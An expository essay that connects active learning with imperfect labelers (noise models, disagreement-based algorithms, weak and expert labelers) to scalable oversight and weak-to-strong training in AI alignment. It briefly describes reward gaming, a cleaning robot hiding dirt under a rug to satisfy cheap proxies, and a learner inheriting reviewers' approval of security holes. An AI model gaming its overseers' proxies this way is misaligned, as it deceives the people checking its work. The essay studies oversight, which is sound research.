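# Learning from imperfect oversight: what active learning theory with a fallible labeler tells AI alignment

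## The two problems and how they match

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learning algorithm picks the examples that a person should label. It developed because raw data cost little, while labels take human time. Recorded speech is easy to collect, for example, but someone must then mark where every phoneme in the waveform starts and stops, as Dasgupta observes in *Two faces of active learning*. Labeling the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023). Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but labels cost more when only a physician or a senior engineer can give them. It then makes sense to look for someone cheaper who is right most of the time.

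AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, faces much the same labeling problem. Developers train models partly on human judgments of the models' outputs, and those judgments become slow and unreliable when the outputs are long programs or pieces of scientific research. In both fields, a learner has many easily obtained judgments, some wrong, and few or no reliable ones.

### Finding a threshold with few labels

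The standard first example in active learning has points on a line and an unknown cut-off w. Points at or above w have the label +, points below it have the label −, and for now the labeler makes no mistakes. The learner has to guess w. The error of a guess is the probability that a new point falls between the guess and w, since those are the points the guess gets wrong.

Suppose first that the learner gets labels for n randomly drawn points. These labels show only that w lies between the highest point labeled − and the lowest point labeled +. That gap typically contains a share of the data on the order of 1/n, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels. Most of these labels are redundant, because the other labels already determine the label of a point far from w.

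Suppose the learner instead draws the same 1/ε points without labels and sorts them. Their hidden labels must be a run of − followed by a run of +. The learner first asks for the label of the middle point. If it is +, the change happens at or below that point, and the learner next asks about the point a quarter of the way along. If it is −, the learner next asks about the point three quarters of the way along. Each answer halves the range where the change can be, so about log₂(1/ε) questions are enough. For ε = 0.001, the learner needs 10 questions, while random labeling needs about 1,000 labels. Ten are enough because the change can fall in 1,001 places among 1,000 points, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Dasgupta compares a million labels with about 20.

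This saving is not typical. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives a simple case in which it disappears. An interval replaces the cut-off, with points inside it labeled + and all others −, and the interval covers only one of 1,000 points. Each answer of − then rules out only one candidate, so in the worst case the learner has to ask about nearly all of them.

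The number of labels a learner needs also depends on how its questions are chosen. Wang and Dughmi distinguish a passive learner, which gets labels on random points, from a pool-based learner, which picks from a given stock of unlabeled points, and from a learner that may invent any input. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, with no assumption about how the data are distributed, the pool-based learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while the one that invents inputs needs only on the order of log(1/ε). However, a human labeler may be unable to interpret invented inputs. Pool-based learners can achieve the exponential saving only on a fairly limited family of problems, and Zhu adds that the labels must also be fairly clean. In binary search, for example, a wrong answer to the first question makes the learner discard the half of the line that contains w and never return to it.

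### The terms of the theory

The *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers that the learner may output; above, it was the set of all cut-offs. Its size matters, but most classes are infinite, so theorists measure them by *VC dimension*, written d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off can give one point either label, but with two points it can never make the left one + and the right one −, so cut-offs have d = 1. Intervals have d = 2 and straight lines in the plane have d = 3. When the points to be labeled are chosen at random, d mostly determines how many labels the learner needs, and Dasgupta gives roughly d/ε² as the number that brings it within ε of the best classifier in its class. This is not true of active learning, where cut-offs allow the exponential saving and intervals allow none, even though their VC dimensions differ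 by only one.

Real labels seldom follow any rule in the class exactly. Two patients with the same test result may have different diagnoses, and then no cut-off on that test is right about both. The *best-in-class error*, ν, is the error of the best classifier the class contains, and the *excess error* of a learned classifier is how much worse than that it does. If the best cut-off misjudges 4% of patients and the learned one 5%, then ν is 0.04 and the excess error 0.01. *Agnostic learning* is learning that does not assume ν = 0. The usual goal, for a learned classifier h, is

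err(h) ≤ ν + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ is a small allowance for bad luck in the draw of the data. *Label complexity* is the number of labels a method needs to reach that goal.

At any stage of active learning, the labels collected so far leave some classifiers as candidates. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two of those candidates give different answers. In the cut-off example, it is the gap between the highest − and the lowest +. The learner can infer the label of any input outside the region, so it only needs to ask about inputs inside it. How many labels this saves depends on how quickly the region shrinks.

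### A second, cheaper labeler

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, add a second source of labels to this setting. In their example of medical image classification, a physician (the *expert labeler*) gives expensive labels that count as correct by definition, and a medical resident (the *weak labeler*) gives much cheaper ones that are sometimes wrong. The learner can ask either of them to label any image. Its error is measured only against the physician's labels, and its label complexity is the number of labels it requests from the physician. The aim is to get within ε of the error of the best classifier in the class with as few of those requests as possible.

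Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the resident to be wrong on any input. Some earlier models treated a weak labeler as a noisier copy of the expert, with errors spread evenly over all inputs. Such errors cancel out if the learner asks often enough, but a *systematic error* does not. Suppose each image reduces to a score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the physician's cut-off is 0.50 while the resident's is 0.55. A learner that consults only the resident will settle on 0.55 and misjudge 5% of patients, no matter how many labels it collects.

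The resident's labels can still be useful. If the learner has good reason to think the two cut-offs lie within 0.1 of each other, it needs the physician's help only to search a stretch of width 0.2. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 then takes 8 expert labels instead of 10 by binary search, or about 200 instead of 1,000 if the questions fall at random within that stretch. The gain is largest where active learning alone does little, and it depends entirely on knowing roughly where the resident can be trusted.

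### The oversight problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a very similar arrangement. Later authors treat this research agenda's definition of *scalable oversight* as the original one. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The goal is roughly that a user would still be happy after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps dirt under a rug can do well on these signals without achieving the real goal. In this first sense, scalable oversight is the problem of making good use of limited oversight, for instance by combining a few looks at the true objective with "frequent calls to an imperfect proxy".

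The agenda frames this as a learning problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by collecting reward. Here it sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, called episodes, but is scored on all of them. The visible episodes can be a random subset, or the agent can request the ones that would teach it most. *Concrete Problems* calls the second version the active learning setting and judges it the "most interesting". It also describes an important subtask, learning which proxies predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. In the medical example, this would mean predicting which images the resident and the physician differ on. Active learning has therefore been linked to scalable oversight since scalable oversight was first defined.

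The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted from the cost of supervision toward the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) deliberately return to the 2016 sense and treat the problem as reducing the cost of good supervision.

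The comparison with active learning depends on whether the trouble is cost or ability. If it is cost, an expert labeler exists and the question is how to spend a budget on its labels, whereas if it is ability, there may be nobody whose label settles the right answer. Mallen and Belrose's example of subtle security holes in AI-written software falls near the border between the two, since correct labels are obtainable but extremely expensive. Once labels cost more than any budget covers, the distinction stops mattering because they are unavailable in practice.

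### A small model in the supervisor's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, begin from the problem of ability. Their work, done at OpenAI and first released in 2023, starts from the worry that a future model might write a million lines of code that no human evaluator can judge reliably. Such models were not available to experiment on, so the researchers moved the whole problem down a level and let a small language model play the human. For each task they took three steps:

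1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the *weak teacher*. Its predictions on examples held back from its training are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, on those weak labels.
3. For comparison, they fine-tuned a large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

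The three accuracies combine into one score, the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. PGR would be 1 if the student reached the ceiling, 0 if it did no better than its teacher, and negative if it did worse. Because PGR is a fraction of the gap, the same 12-point gain would give 0.4 if the ceiling were 90%.

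When a student ends up more accurate than the teacher whose labels trained it, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Burns and colleagues found it in almost all of their settings, though the students generally stayed well short of the ceiling. They argue that a student can surpass its teacher, even though training rewards it for copying the teacher's mistakes, because a large pretrained model probably has a good representation of the task already, so the labels need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

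This experiment uses correct labels to train the teacher, train the ceiling model, and evaluate all three models at the end, but not to train the student. Burns and colleagues note that correct labels would not be available in the situation they ultimately care about, where models solve tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore compute PGR in this experiment, but not in that situation.

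### Matching the parts

Zhang and Chaudhuri had medical images in mind, and Burns and colleagues list weakly supervised learning and learning from noisy labels as related work, but not active learning. Mallen and Belrose connect the two problems more directly. They list active learning among the directions that *Concrete Problems* proposed, try one active learning method, and point out that Burns and colleagues never consider spending part of a budget on a few high-quality labels. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a recent theory paper, also connects them. It argues that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come more from facts it has learned than from raw computation, and that research on scalable oversight should therefore center on learning.

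The table below shows how the three set-ups correspond. Its third column is based on the definitions above, not on any one author's comparison.

| | Active learning with two labelers | Scalable oversight, 2016 sense | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labeler | Medical resident | Cheap proxy, such as visible dirt | Small fine-tuned model |
| Expert labeler | Physician | Detailed human evaluation | None during the student's training |
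| Learner | Classifier from a fixed hypothesis class | Reinforcement learning agent | Large pretrained model |
| Target | The physician's labels | True reward on all episodes | Correct labels |
| What is scarce | Expert labels | Looks at the true reward | Correct labels, to the point of absence |
| Who chooses the questions | The learner | The agent, in the active version | The experimenter, in advance |
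| Measure of success | Excess error, and number of expert labels | Reward on all episodes, and number of feedback requests | PGR |

The row on who chooses the questions shows a difference that the other rows do not. Burns and colleagues' student model learns from a fixed batch of weak labels and cannot query the examples it is uncertain about. In the theory's terms, it is a passive learner with only a weak labeler, like the learner that settled on 0.55. If it does better than that learner, the improvement must come from something other than the choice of questions.

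Active learning and alignment use "strong" for different parties. In active learning it describes the labeler. Zhang and Chaudhuri's "strong labeler" is the physician, and Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, uses "strong" for labelers who are costly and accurate. In alignment it describes the learner. In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), the expert is weak, because the task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. The terms *expert labeler* and *strong student* distinguish the two. Expert labels also have several names. Burns and colleagues call them "ground truth", Mallen and Belrose call them "high-quality" labels, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, call them "anchors".

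Boosting, an older branch of learning theory, uses "weak learner" in a different sense, to mean a learning algorithm that does slightly better than guessing. The definition in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) requires an error of at most 1/2 − γ, so with γ = 0.05 the algorithm's classifiers may be wrong 45% of the time. A strong learner reaches any desired accuracy, given enough data. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) recounts that Kearns and Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong one, and that Schapire proved it can. In this line of work, which includes *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022), the labels are correct and the classifiers that boosting combines are weak.

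The two fields differ in two ways that matter more than their terminology. First, classical active learning theory gives the learner no prior knowledge beyond the labeler's, whereas weak-to-strong training depends on such knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) even includes it in its model as an assumption about what the student learned in pretraining. Second, weak-to-strong work usually has no expert to ask. *Trust Functions* (2026) is an exception, since it uses a small, correctly labeled set to train a filter for the weak labels.

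## Learning from a single labeler who makes mistakes

Binary search finds a cut-off among 1,000 points in ten questions if every answer is right. When some answers are wrong, the number of labels a learner needs depends on both the number of mistakes and their pattern. A learner can average out some mistakes with a few extra labels and others only with a great many, but some mistakes remain however many labels it averages.

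### Four patterns of mistakes

Theorists call wrong labels *noise*. Let h* be the best classifier in the hypothesis class, and let the *flip rate* η(x) be the probability that the labeler's answer on input x differs from that of h*. Four assumptions about the flip rate are standard, and each one below allows more than the one before it:

- *Random classification noise.* The flip rate is the same on every input and is below 1/2. A resident who presses the wrong key 30% of the time, whatever the image, fits this description.
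- *Massart noise*, or bounded noise. The flip rate may differ from input to input, but it stays under a fixed limit below 1/2. The resident might be wrong on 5% of sharp images and 40% of blurred ones. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) notes that this kind of noise can be adversarial, so the worst flips may fall wherever they do most harm.
- *Tsybakov noise.* The flip rate may climb all the way to 1/2, typically near the decision boundary, but inputs that are nearly coin flips must be rare. Precisely, the share of inputs with η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t is at most on the order of t^(1/β), and a larger β allows more of these hard inputs.
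- *Agnostic noise.* The theory assumes nothing about the flip rate. The labeler may be wrong every single time on certain inputs, and the best-in-class error ν is the only measure of how badly the labels fit.

Zhang (2017), in *Part II*, of a tutorial on active learning, puts random, Tsybakov and agnostic noise in this same order of difficulty.

Active learners encounter more noise than passive ones because the examples that would teach them most are typically the ones the labeler is most likely to get wrong. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" for this reason. Suppose the images' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right cut-off is 0.50, and the resident's flip rate is 50% at the cut-off and falls by one percentage point with every 0.01 of distance from it. This is Tsybakov noise with β = 1. Once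 binary search has narrowed the range to 1/32 of the line, the next image to be labeled is within 0.02 of the cut-off, where the resident is wrong at least 48% of the time.

### Asking the same question again

If each answer is a fresh draw, the learner can overcome random flips by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. With a flip rate of 30%, the majority of three answers is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The probability falls to 16% with five answers, 5% with 15, 1.2% with 29 and 0.95% with 31, so 31 answers give 99% confidence in one label.

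A binary search needs all ten of its labels to be right. For 99% confidence in the whole search, each majority vote can be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. This requires asking each question 55 times, for a total of 550 answers instead of 10. But halving ε still adds only one more question and its repeats, so the learner keeps the exponential saving.

The number of repeats grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 45%, it is about 16 times as large as at 30%, and 99% confidence in a single label takes more than 500 answers. Massart noise sets a fixed limit on the flip rate, which also limits the number of repeats. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) credits Kääriäinen with showing in 2006 that bounded noise increases the number of queries over the noise-free case by only constant and logarithmic factors.

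Tsybakov noise has no such limit. An image scored 0.51 in the example above has a flip rate of 49%, and settling its label with 99% confidence would take more than 13,000 answers. A learner should give up on such an image, since putting the cut-off at 0.51 loses only 1% accuracy. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) built an algorithm that repeats questions but also estimates how variable the answers are, to avoid using too many queries on the noisiest points. They proved that under Tsybakov noise, except at extreme values of the noise parameters, the best active learner eventually needs fewer labels than the best passive one for every class of finite VC dimension.

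All of this depends on the labeler being right more often than not on each input. The resident whose cut-off is 0.55 instead of 0.50 fails this condition on images scored between the two. Shown an image scored 0.52, this resident answers − every time, so 31 repeats produce 31 wrong answers. If the resident also carelessly flips 30% of these judgments at random, a single answer on this image is wrong 70% of the time, but the majority of 31 answers is wrong 99% of the time. Taking the majority removes the effect of the careless flips, which were the only source of right answers on this image. Asking 31 different residents would not help either if they had all learned the same wrong cut-off.

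### Asking only where classifiers disagree

An algorithm for arbitrary mistakes therefore cannot trust a single answer, and it cannot count on repeats either. Balcan and colleagues gave the first one, which they named A², for Agnostic Active. It is a robust version of an older method for noise-free labels, known as CAL after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL picks a random input from the disagreement region, asks for its label, and discards every classifier that the answer contradicts. One wrong answer can make it discard h* for good. A² waits for statistical evidence before discarding anything, and works in rounds:

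1. *Keep the plausible classifiers.* At the start, this is the whole hypothesis class. The algorithm works out the disagreement region.
2. *Query only where they disagree.* The algorithm draws random inputs from that region and asks the labeler about them.
3. *Prune.* From these labels, the algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's error inside the region. It discards any candidate whose lower bound is above another candidate's upper bound.
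4. *Repeat* on the smaller region, until the best remaining candidate is certain enough to be within ε of the optimum.

Suppose that in some round the sample is large enough to estimate every candidate's error rate to within 5 percentage points, and that the best candidate disagrees with 12% of the labels. Its true error is then at most 17%. A candidate that disagrees with 25% of the labels has a true error of at least 20%, so the learner discards it. A candidate that disagrees with 20% might have a true error of only 15%, so the learner keeps it for the next round.

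The random draw in step 2 matters because the labels are noisy. A classifier can do badly on the questions the learner happened to choose and still be the best one on the data as a whole, which Balcan and colleagues identify as the main challenge of the agnostic case. Drawing at random inside the disagreement region avoids this problem. The candidates all give the same answers outside the region, so they make the same mistakes there, and the one that does best inside is also best overall. Without noise, any informative question would do, because a single contradiction would rule a classifier out wherever it occurred.

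The restriction also lowers the precision the learner needs. If the region holds 20% of the data, a difference of 0.05 in error inside it is a difference of only 0.01 overall. Each round at least halves the region, so about log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough, and A² never needs many more labels than random labeling would.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) observe in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that algorithms like A² typically have to list every classifier in the class, which is usually infeasible, and that they rely on error bounds loose enough to waste labels. The paper's method considers inputs one at a time and requests each label with a probability p, which is higher where the remaining candidate classifiers differ more. It weights each label it receives by 1/p, so a label it had a 25% chance of requesting counts four times. This keeps the labeled sample representative of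 all the data. In their experiments, the method needed substantially fewer labels than passive learning to reach the same accuracy.

### The disagreement coefficient

How fast the disagreement region shrinks depends on the hypothesis class and the data. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures this. Take every classifier that differs from h* on at most a share r of the inputs, and call this set B(h*, r). Although each of them is close to h*, they may differ from it in different places, so that together they put a much larger share of the inputs in dispute. θ is the largest ratio between that disputed share and r:

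θ = sup over r > ε of Pr[x is in the disagreement region of B(h*, r)] / r.

*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it as how much of the space is still ambiguous among hypotheses with error at most r, relative to r.

For cut-offs on evenly spread data, the classifiers within r of the true cut-off w are those between w − r and w + r. They disagree only on that stretch, which has width 2r, so θ is 2r/r = 2. Zhang gives θ on the order of √d for linear boundaries through the center of a sphere with the data spread evenly over its surface. θ is much larger when the true classifier is an interval that covers just one of 1,000 points. Any other one-point interval differs from it on only two points, a share of 0.002, but every one of the 1,000 points is labeled differently by some pair of these intervals. θ is therefore at least 1/0.002 = 500.

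Without noise, the number of labels needed in a round that aims for error ε_k is about d/ε_k times the share of the data in the disagreement region. That share is at most about θε_k, so each round needs about dθ labels, and the total is dθ ln(1/ε).

With agnostic noise, the region stops shrinking. Two classifiers that each disagree with the labels on a share ν of the inputs fit the labels equally well, but they can differ from each other on as much as 2ν of the inputs. The region therefore still covers a share p of roughly θν. If the errors of h* fall inside the region, its error rate there is ν/p, and the learner must get within ε/p of that rate. Ordinary random sampling inside the region takes about d × (ν/p) / (ε/p)² labels, which simplifies to dνp/ε². Substituting p = θν gives dθν²/ε².

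Adding the two parts, and leaving out constants and logarithms, disagreement-based learning needs about

dθ (1 + ν²/ε²)

labels. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, gives essentially this bound, with its logarithms, for a later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni.

The table uses the formulas in Zhang's tutorial with d = 10 and θ = 3, which are roughly right for linear boundaries in ten dimensions. It omits constants and most logarithms, and the last row keeps only the leading term, so the numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

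| Labeler | Random labeling | Active learning | Active, ε = 0.01 | Active, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | d/ε | θd ln(1/ε) | 140 | 210 |
| Flips 30% at random | d/((1 − 2η)ε) | θd ln(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)² | 860 | 1,300 |
| Tsybakov noise, β = 1 | d/ε^1.5 | θd/ε | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Arbitrary mistakes, ν = 0.1 | dν/ε² | θdν²/ε² | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Ten times more precision costs the learner half as many labels again under random flips, and a hundred times as many under arbitrary mistakes.

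### The ν²/ε² lower bound

No active learning algorithm can avoid the hundredfold increase on every distribution of data. Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that for any hypothesis class and any ν larger than ε, there is some distribution of data on which every active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to dν²/ε².

The argument treats noisy labels as coin tosses. Suppose the labels are clean everywhere except on a share 2ν of the inputs, where they are almost fair coin flips. Even the best classifier is wrong on about half of those inputs, so its error is about ν. If the flips lean one way by an amount proportional to ε/ν, guessing the wrong direction adds about ε to the error, so the learner must find out which way they lean. Detecting a lean of size g takes on the order of 1/g² tosses, which is ν²/ε² here. Choosing which questions to ask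 does not help, because every question in the noisy part is equally uninformative. The factor d appears when the noisy part consists of d separate groups of inputs, each with its own lean.

This also limits how much active learning can save. With T random labels, as Beygelzimer and colleagues point out, a passive learner gets within about √(dν/T) of the best error. Getting within ε therefore takes T = dν/ε² labels. The lower bound for active learning equals νT, so an active learner can at best reduce the bill to a fraction ν of the passive one. For d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the leading terms are

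- passive: 10 × 0.1 / 0.01² = 10,000 labels;
- active, at best: 10 × 0.1² / 0.01² = 1,000 labels.

If the best classifier in the class matches the labeler on only 70% of inputs, ν is 0.3 and the figures are 30,000 and 9,000. The worse the class fits the labels, the less the learner gains by choosing its questions well.

When ν is small compared with ε, however, the term ν²/ε² hardly matters. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, restate one of the guarantees for A²: the number of labels it needs to find a cut-off grows only as log(1/ε), as long as ε is more than 16 times ν. With ν = 0.001, ε must be above 0.016.

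### Active learning always helps

The guarantee for disagreement-based learning includes a factor of θ that the lower bound dν²/ε² lacks. In the example, θ = 3 raises the number of labels for active learning from 1,000 to 3,000, and θ = 10 raises it to 10,000, which is no better than random labeling. For the one-point interval, the guarantee is useless. For nearly two decades it was unclear whether classes with a large θ really need that many labels or whether the algorithms were using more than necessary.

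Price and Zhou give an example in which a disagreement-based learner wastes queries even though the labels are noise-free. There are 1,024 classifiers and 1,034 points. Among the first 1,024 points, each classifier labels only one +, and that point is different for each classifier. On the last ten points, each classifier's labels spell out its number in binary, so querying those ten points identifies the right classifier. But for every point, some pair of classifiers disagrees on the label, so a disagreement-based learner treats all the points alike and starts by sampling them more or less evenly.

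Price and Zhou's algorithm looks for the questions that split the candidates most evenly. Each time a candidate disagrees with the labeler, the algorithm multiplies that candidate's weight by about 0.82 rather than discarding it, so one bad answer does little damage. It also spreads its questions over many informative points, because if it always asked the single best question, an adversary would know which label to corrupt. Independent random errors don't target particular labels in this way. The number of queries is within a factor of about log N of the best possible, where N is at most the number of classifiers, provided ε is at least a constant times ν. Doing better than a logarithmic factor in general is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

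*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question for labels with substantial noise. Its new algorithm removes θ from the leading term, and for every hypothesis class that term is smaller than the leading term for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. The 1,000 labels in the example are therefore achievable for any θ, up to constants, logarithms and smaller added terms.

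The result is consistent with the failure of binary search on intervals. In that case ν = 0, so the leading term vanishes and the remaining terms account for all the labels needed. As ν/ε grows, the leading term dominates, and active and passive learners both use most of their labels on a task like telling slightly biased coins from fair ones. An active learner can request labels only in the noisy region, while a passive learner gets most of its labels from places where there is nothing left to learn.

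### Labelers who can answer "I don't know"

A learner can need far fewer answers when the labeler admits to being unsure. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a labeler who may answer +, − or "I don't know", and whose answers may also be wrong. They compare two residents. Neither can give a useful answer to a share 1 − Δ^γ of the questions at distance Δ from the cut-off, where the constant γ sets how quickly they improve with distance. On those questions, one resident guesses at random and the other abstains. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about 1/ε^(2γ) answers from the resident who guesses and 1/ε^γ from the one who abstains. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 answers from the first and 100 from the second.

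The same coin-tossing argument explains the difference. At distance ε from the cut-off, the guesser's answers favor the correct label by an amount proportional to ε^γ, so the learner needs about 1/ε^(2γ) queries to detect which label they favor. The abstainer answers with probability ε^γ and is always right when it does, so the learner needs only one answer, which takes about 1/ε^γ queries.

Abstentions can help locate the cut-off if they become more frequent closer to it. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3 and the probability of an abstention at x is 1 − √|x − 0.3|. The learner starts with the range from 0 to 1 and asks repeatedly at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The labeler gives a definite answer 22% of the time at 0.25, 45% at 0.50 and 67% at 0.75. Since answers are clearly more common at 0.75 than at 0.50, the cut-off must lie closer to 0.50 than to 0.75, and the learner can drop everything above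 0.75 without looking at any of the labels. Each round cuts the range to three quarters of its length.

The algorithm of Yan and colleagues runs two comparisons in parallel, one of abstentions and one of labels, and ends the round as soon as either gives a statistically clear result. It needs no advance knowledge of how often the labeler abstains or errs. When abstentions increase steeply enough toward the boundary, the number of queries it makes does not depend on the rate of wrong labels.

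A flat abstention rate doesn't help the learner in this way. If the labeler abstains on 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, counting abstentions in that stretch tells the learner nothing about where the cut-off is, and it has to rely on the noisy labels. Abstentions are also uninformative about the boundary when people abstain for unrelated reasons. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers crowd workers who can each label only the part of the data they know about. An abstention here is mainly a wasted question, and the learner tries to estimate each worker's unknown abstention pattern while it chooses what to ask. In experiments, this method did better than both passive learning and ordinary active learning at various abstention rates.

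The learned classifier can also abstain on uncertain inputs, for a fixed penalty. It then no longer has to determine which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. Zhu shows that this restores the exponential saving in labels without assuming that noise is low, and extends the result to neural networks.

### The labeler's errors as the target

A resident probably abstains most on the cases they find hardest, which for the resident who uses a cut-off of 0.55 are those near 0.55. Yan and colleagues assume that abstentions cluster around the correct boundary. If they cluster around 0.55 instead, the learner will use them to find the wrong cut-off sooner.

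The guarantees for arbitrary mistakes have the same limitation. Balcan and colleagues define a classifier's error as the probability that it disagrees with the labeler. A² therefore guarantees only a classifier that agrees with the labeler nearly as often as the best one in the class does, which is why it needs no assumption about what causes the mistakes. If the resident is the only labeler, a cut-off of 0.55 has zero error, and A² would meet its guarantee by returning it.

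The results for random, Massart and Tsybakov noise concern the correct classifier because these noise assumptions make the labeler's more frequent answer the right one on practically every input. The assumptions therefore exclude systematic error.

A simple hypothesis class can accidentally protect the learner from some of the labeler's mistakes. Suppose a resident uses the right cut-off of 0.50 but always misses a condition that shows up only at scores between 0.70 and 0.72. No cut-off can reproduce that gap, so the best match to the resident's labels is still 0.50, and the mistake counts toward ν without affecting the result. A much richer class, such as large neural networks, could represent the gap and would copy it.

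Suppose human reviewers are the only source of labels for AI-written code, and they regularly approve one kind of security hole. By the definitions above, "approve" is the correct label for code with that hole. Better-chosen questions, a larger budget and a smaller ε all bring the learner closer to the reviewers' judgment, including their approval of the hole. Without a second source of labels, such as an expert labeler, the reviewers' systematic errors are part of the learner's target.

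## Deciding which questions go to the expert

An expert labeler can correct the weak labeler's mistakes, but only on the questions the learner sends to the expert. If the learner sends every question, it loses the savings from using the cheaper weak labeler, and if it sends too few, it learns the weak labeler's errors. It therefore has to predict, before asking the expert, whether the two labelers would disagree.

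### Mixed labels and low confidence

*Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben David and Shamir, 2012) gave the first theory of how to make this guess. It assumes a weak labeler who is usually right where neighboring examples share a label and less reliable near a boundary between labels. The learner has a random sample with weak labels and can ask an expert for the correct label of any point. It accepts the weak labels where they are uniform and asks the expert where they are mixed. Urner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data distribution, the weak labels reduce the number of expert labels the learner needs.

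Suppose again that images have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the right cut-off is 0.50. The resident is always right, except within 0.05 of the cut-off, where the resident guesses. The learner divides the range into 100 equal stretches and collects 20 weak labels in each. Ninety stretches have 20 identical labels, and the ten around the cut-off almost certainly have mixed labels. The learner needs the physician only for those ten, which hold 10% of the images.

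*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) similarly divides examples into those whose best label it can establish from noisy data and the remaining "boundary samples". One version of the method buys expert labels for the boundary samples only. The paper gives the extra annotation cost as that version's main drawback.

This rule works only if the weak labeler's mistakes make its labels inconsistent with each other. The resident who uses a cut-off of 0.55 is consistent, with labels that change from − to + at 0.55, so a learner looking for mixed labels would consult the physician around 0.55 and accept a long run of wrong labels starting at 0.50. Zhang and Chaudhuri give the example of clustered data in which the weak labeler gets one whole cluster wrong. They expect medical residents to make this kind of mistake, since residents can diagnose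 common cases but may misdiagnose rare ones or a certain type of case.

A classifier's own confidence can also be a poor guide to which cases need an expert. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained several classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, using labels from either people or large language models (LLMs). When the labels came from people, 2–14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90. With labels from one LLM the share was 11–30%, and with labels from another it was 21–39%. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss a larger share of the errors made by classifiers trained on LLM labels. Still, 25,000 LLM labels costing $29 produced better classifiers than $316 of human labels in three of four comparisons.

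One remedy is to check the confidence scores against reliable labels before relying on them. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on an uncertainty score to divide inputs among a fast LLM, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets the thresholds so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit, whatever the data or models. In experiments, this cut annotation costs by 78.51%. If the uncertainty scores predict the models' mistakes poorly, the guarantee still holds, but the experts have to label more inputs.

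### Predicting where the labelers differ

Zhang and Chaudhuri train a second classifier, the *difference classifier*, to predict whether the physician and the resident would label an image differently. If it predicts a difference, the learner asks the physician; otherwise, the learner accepts the resident's label. The rest of the method is the disagreement-based active learning described in the previous section. Here, *difference* always refers to the two labelers, not to candidate classifiers.

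A difference classifier can make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm wastes one expert label, but a missed difference puts a wrong label in the training set, where the learner treats it like any other. Suppose the resident's cut-off is 0.55 and the difference classifier flags images scored from 0.52 to 0.55 but misses those from 0.50 to 0.52. The training labels are then − up to 0.52 and + above it. A cut-off of 0.52 fits these labels perfectly, so the learner chooses it and misjudges 2% of patients, no matter how many more labels it collects. The method is therefore statistically *inconsistent*, meaning that its error does not approach the best possible error as the data grow.

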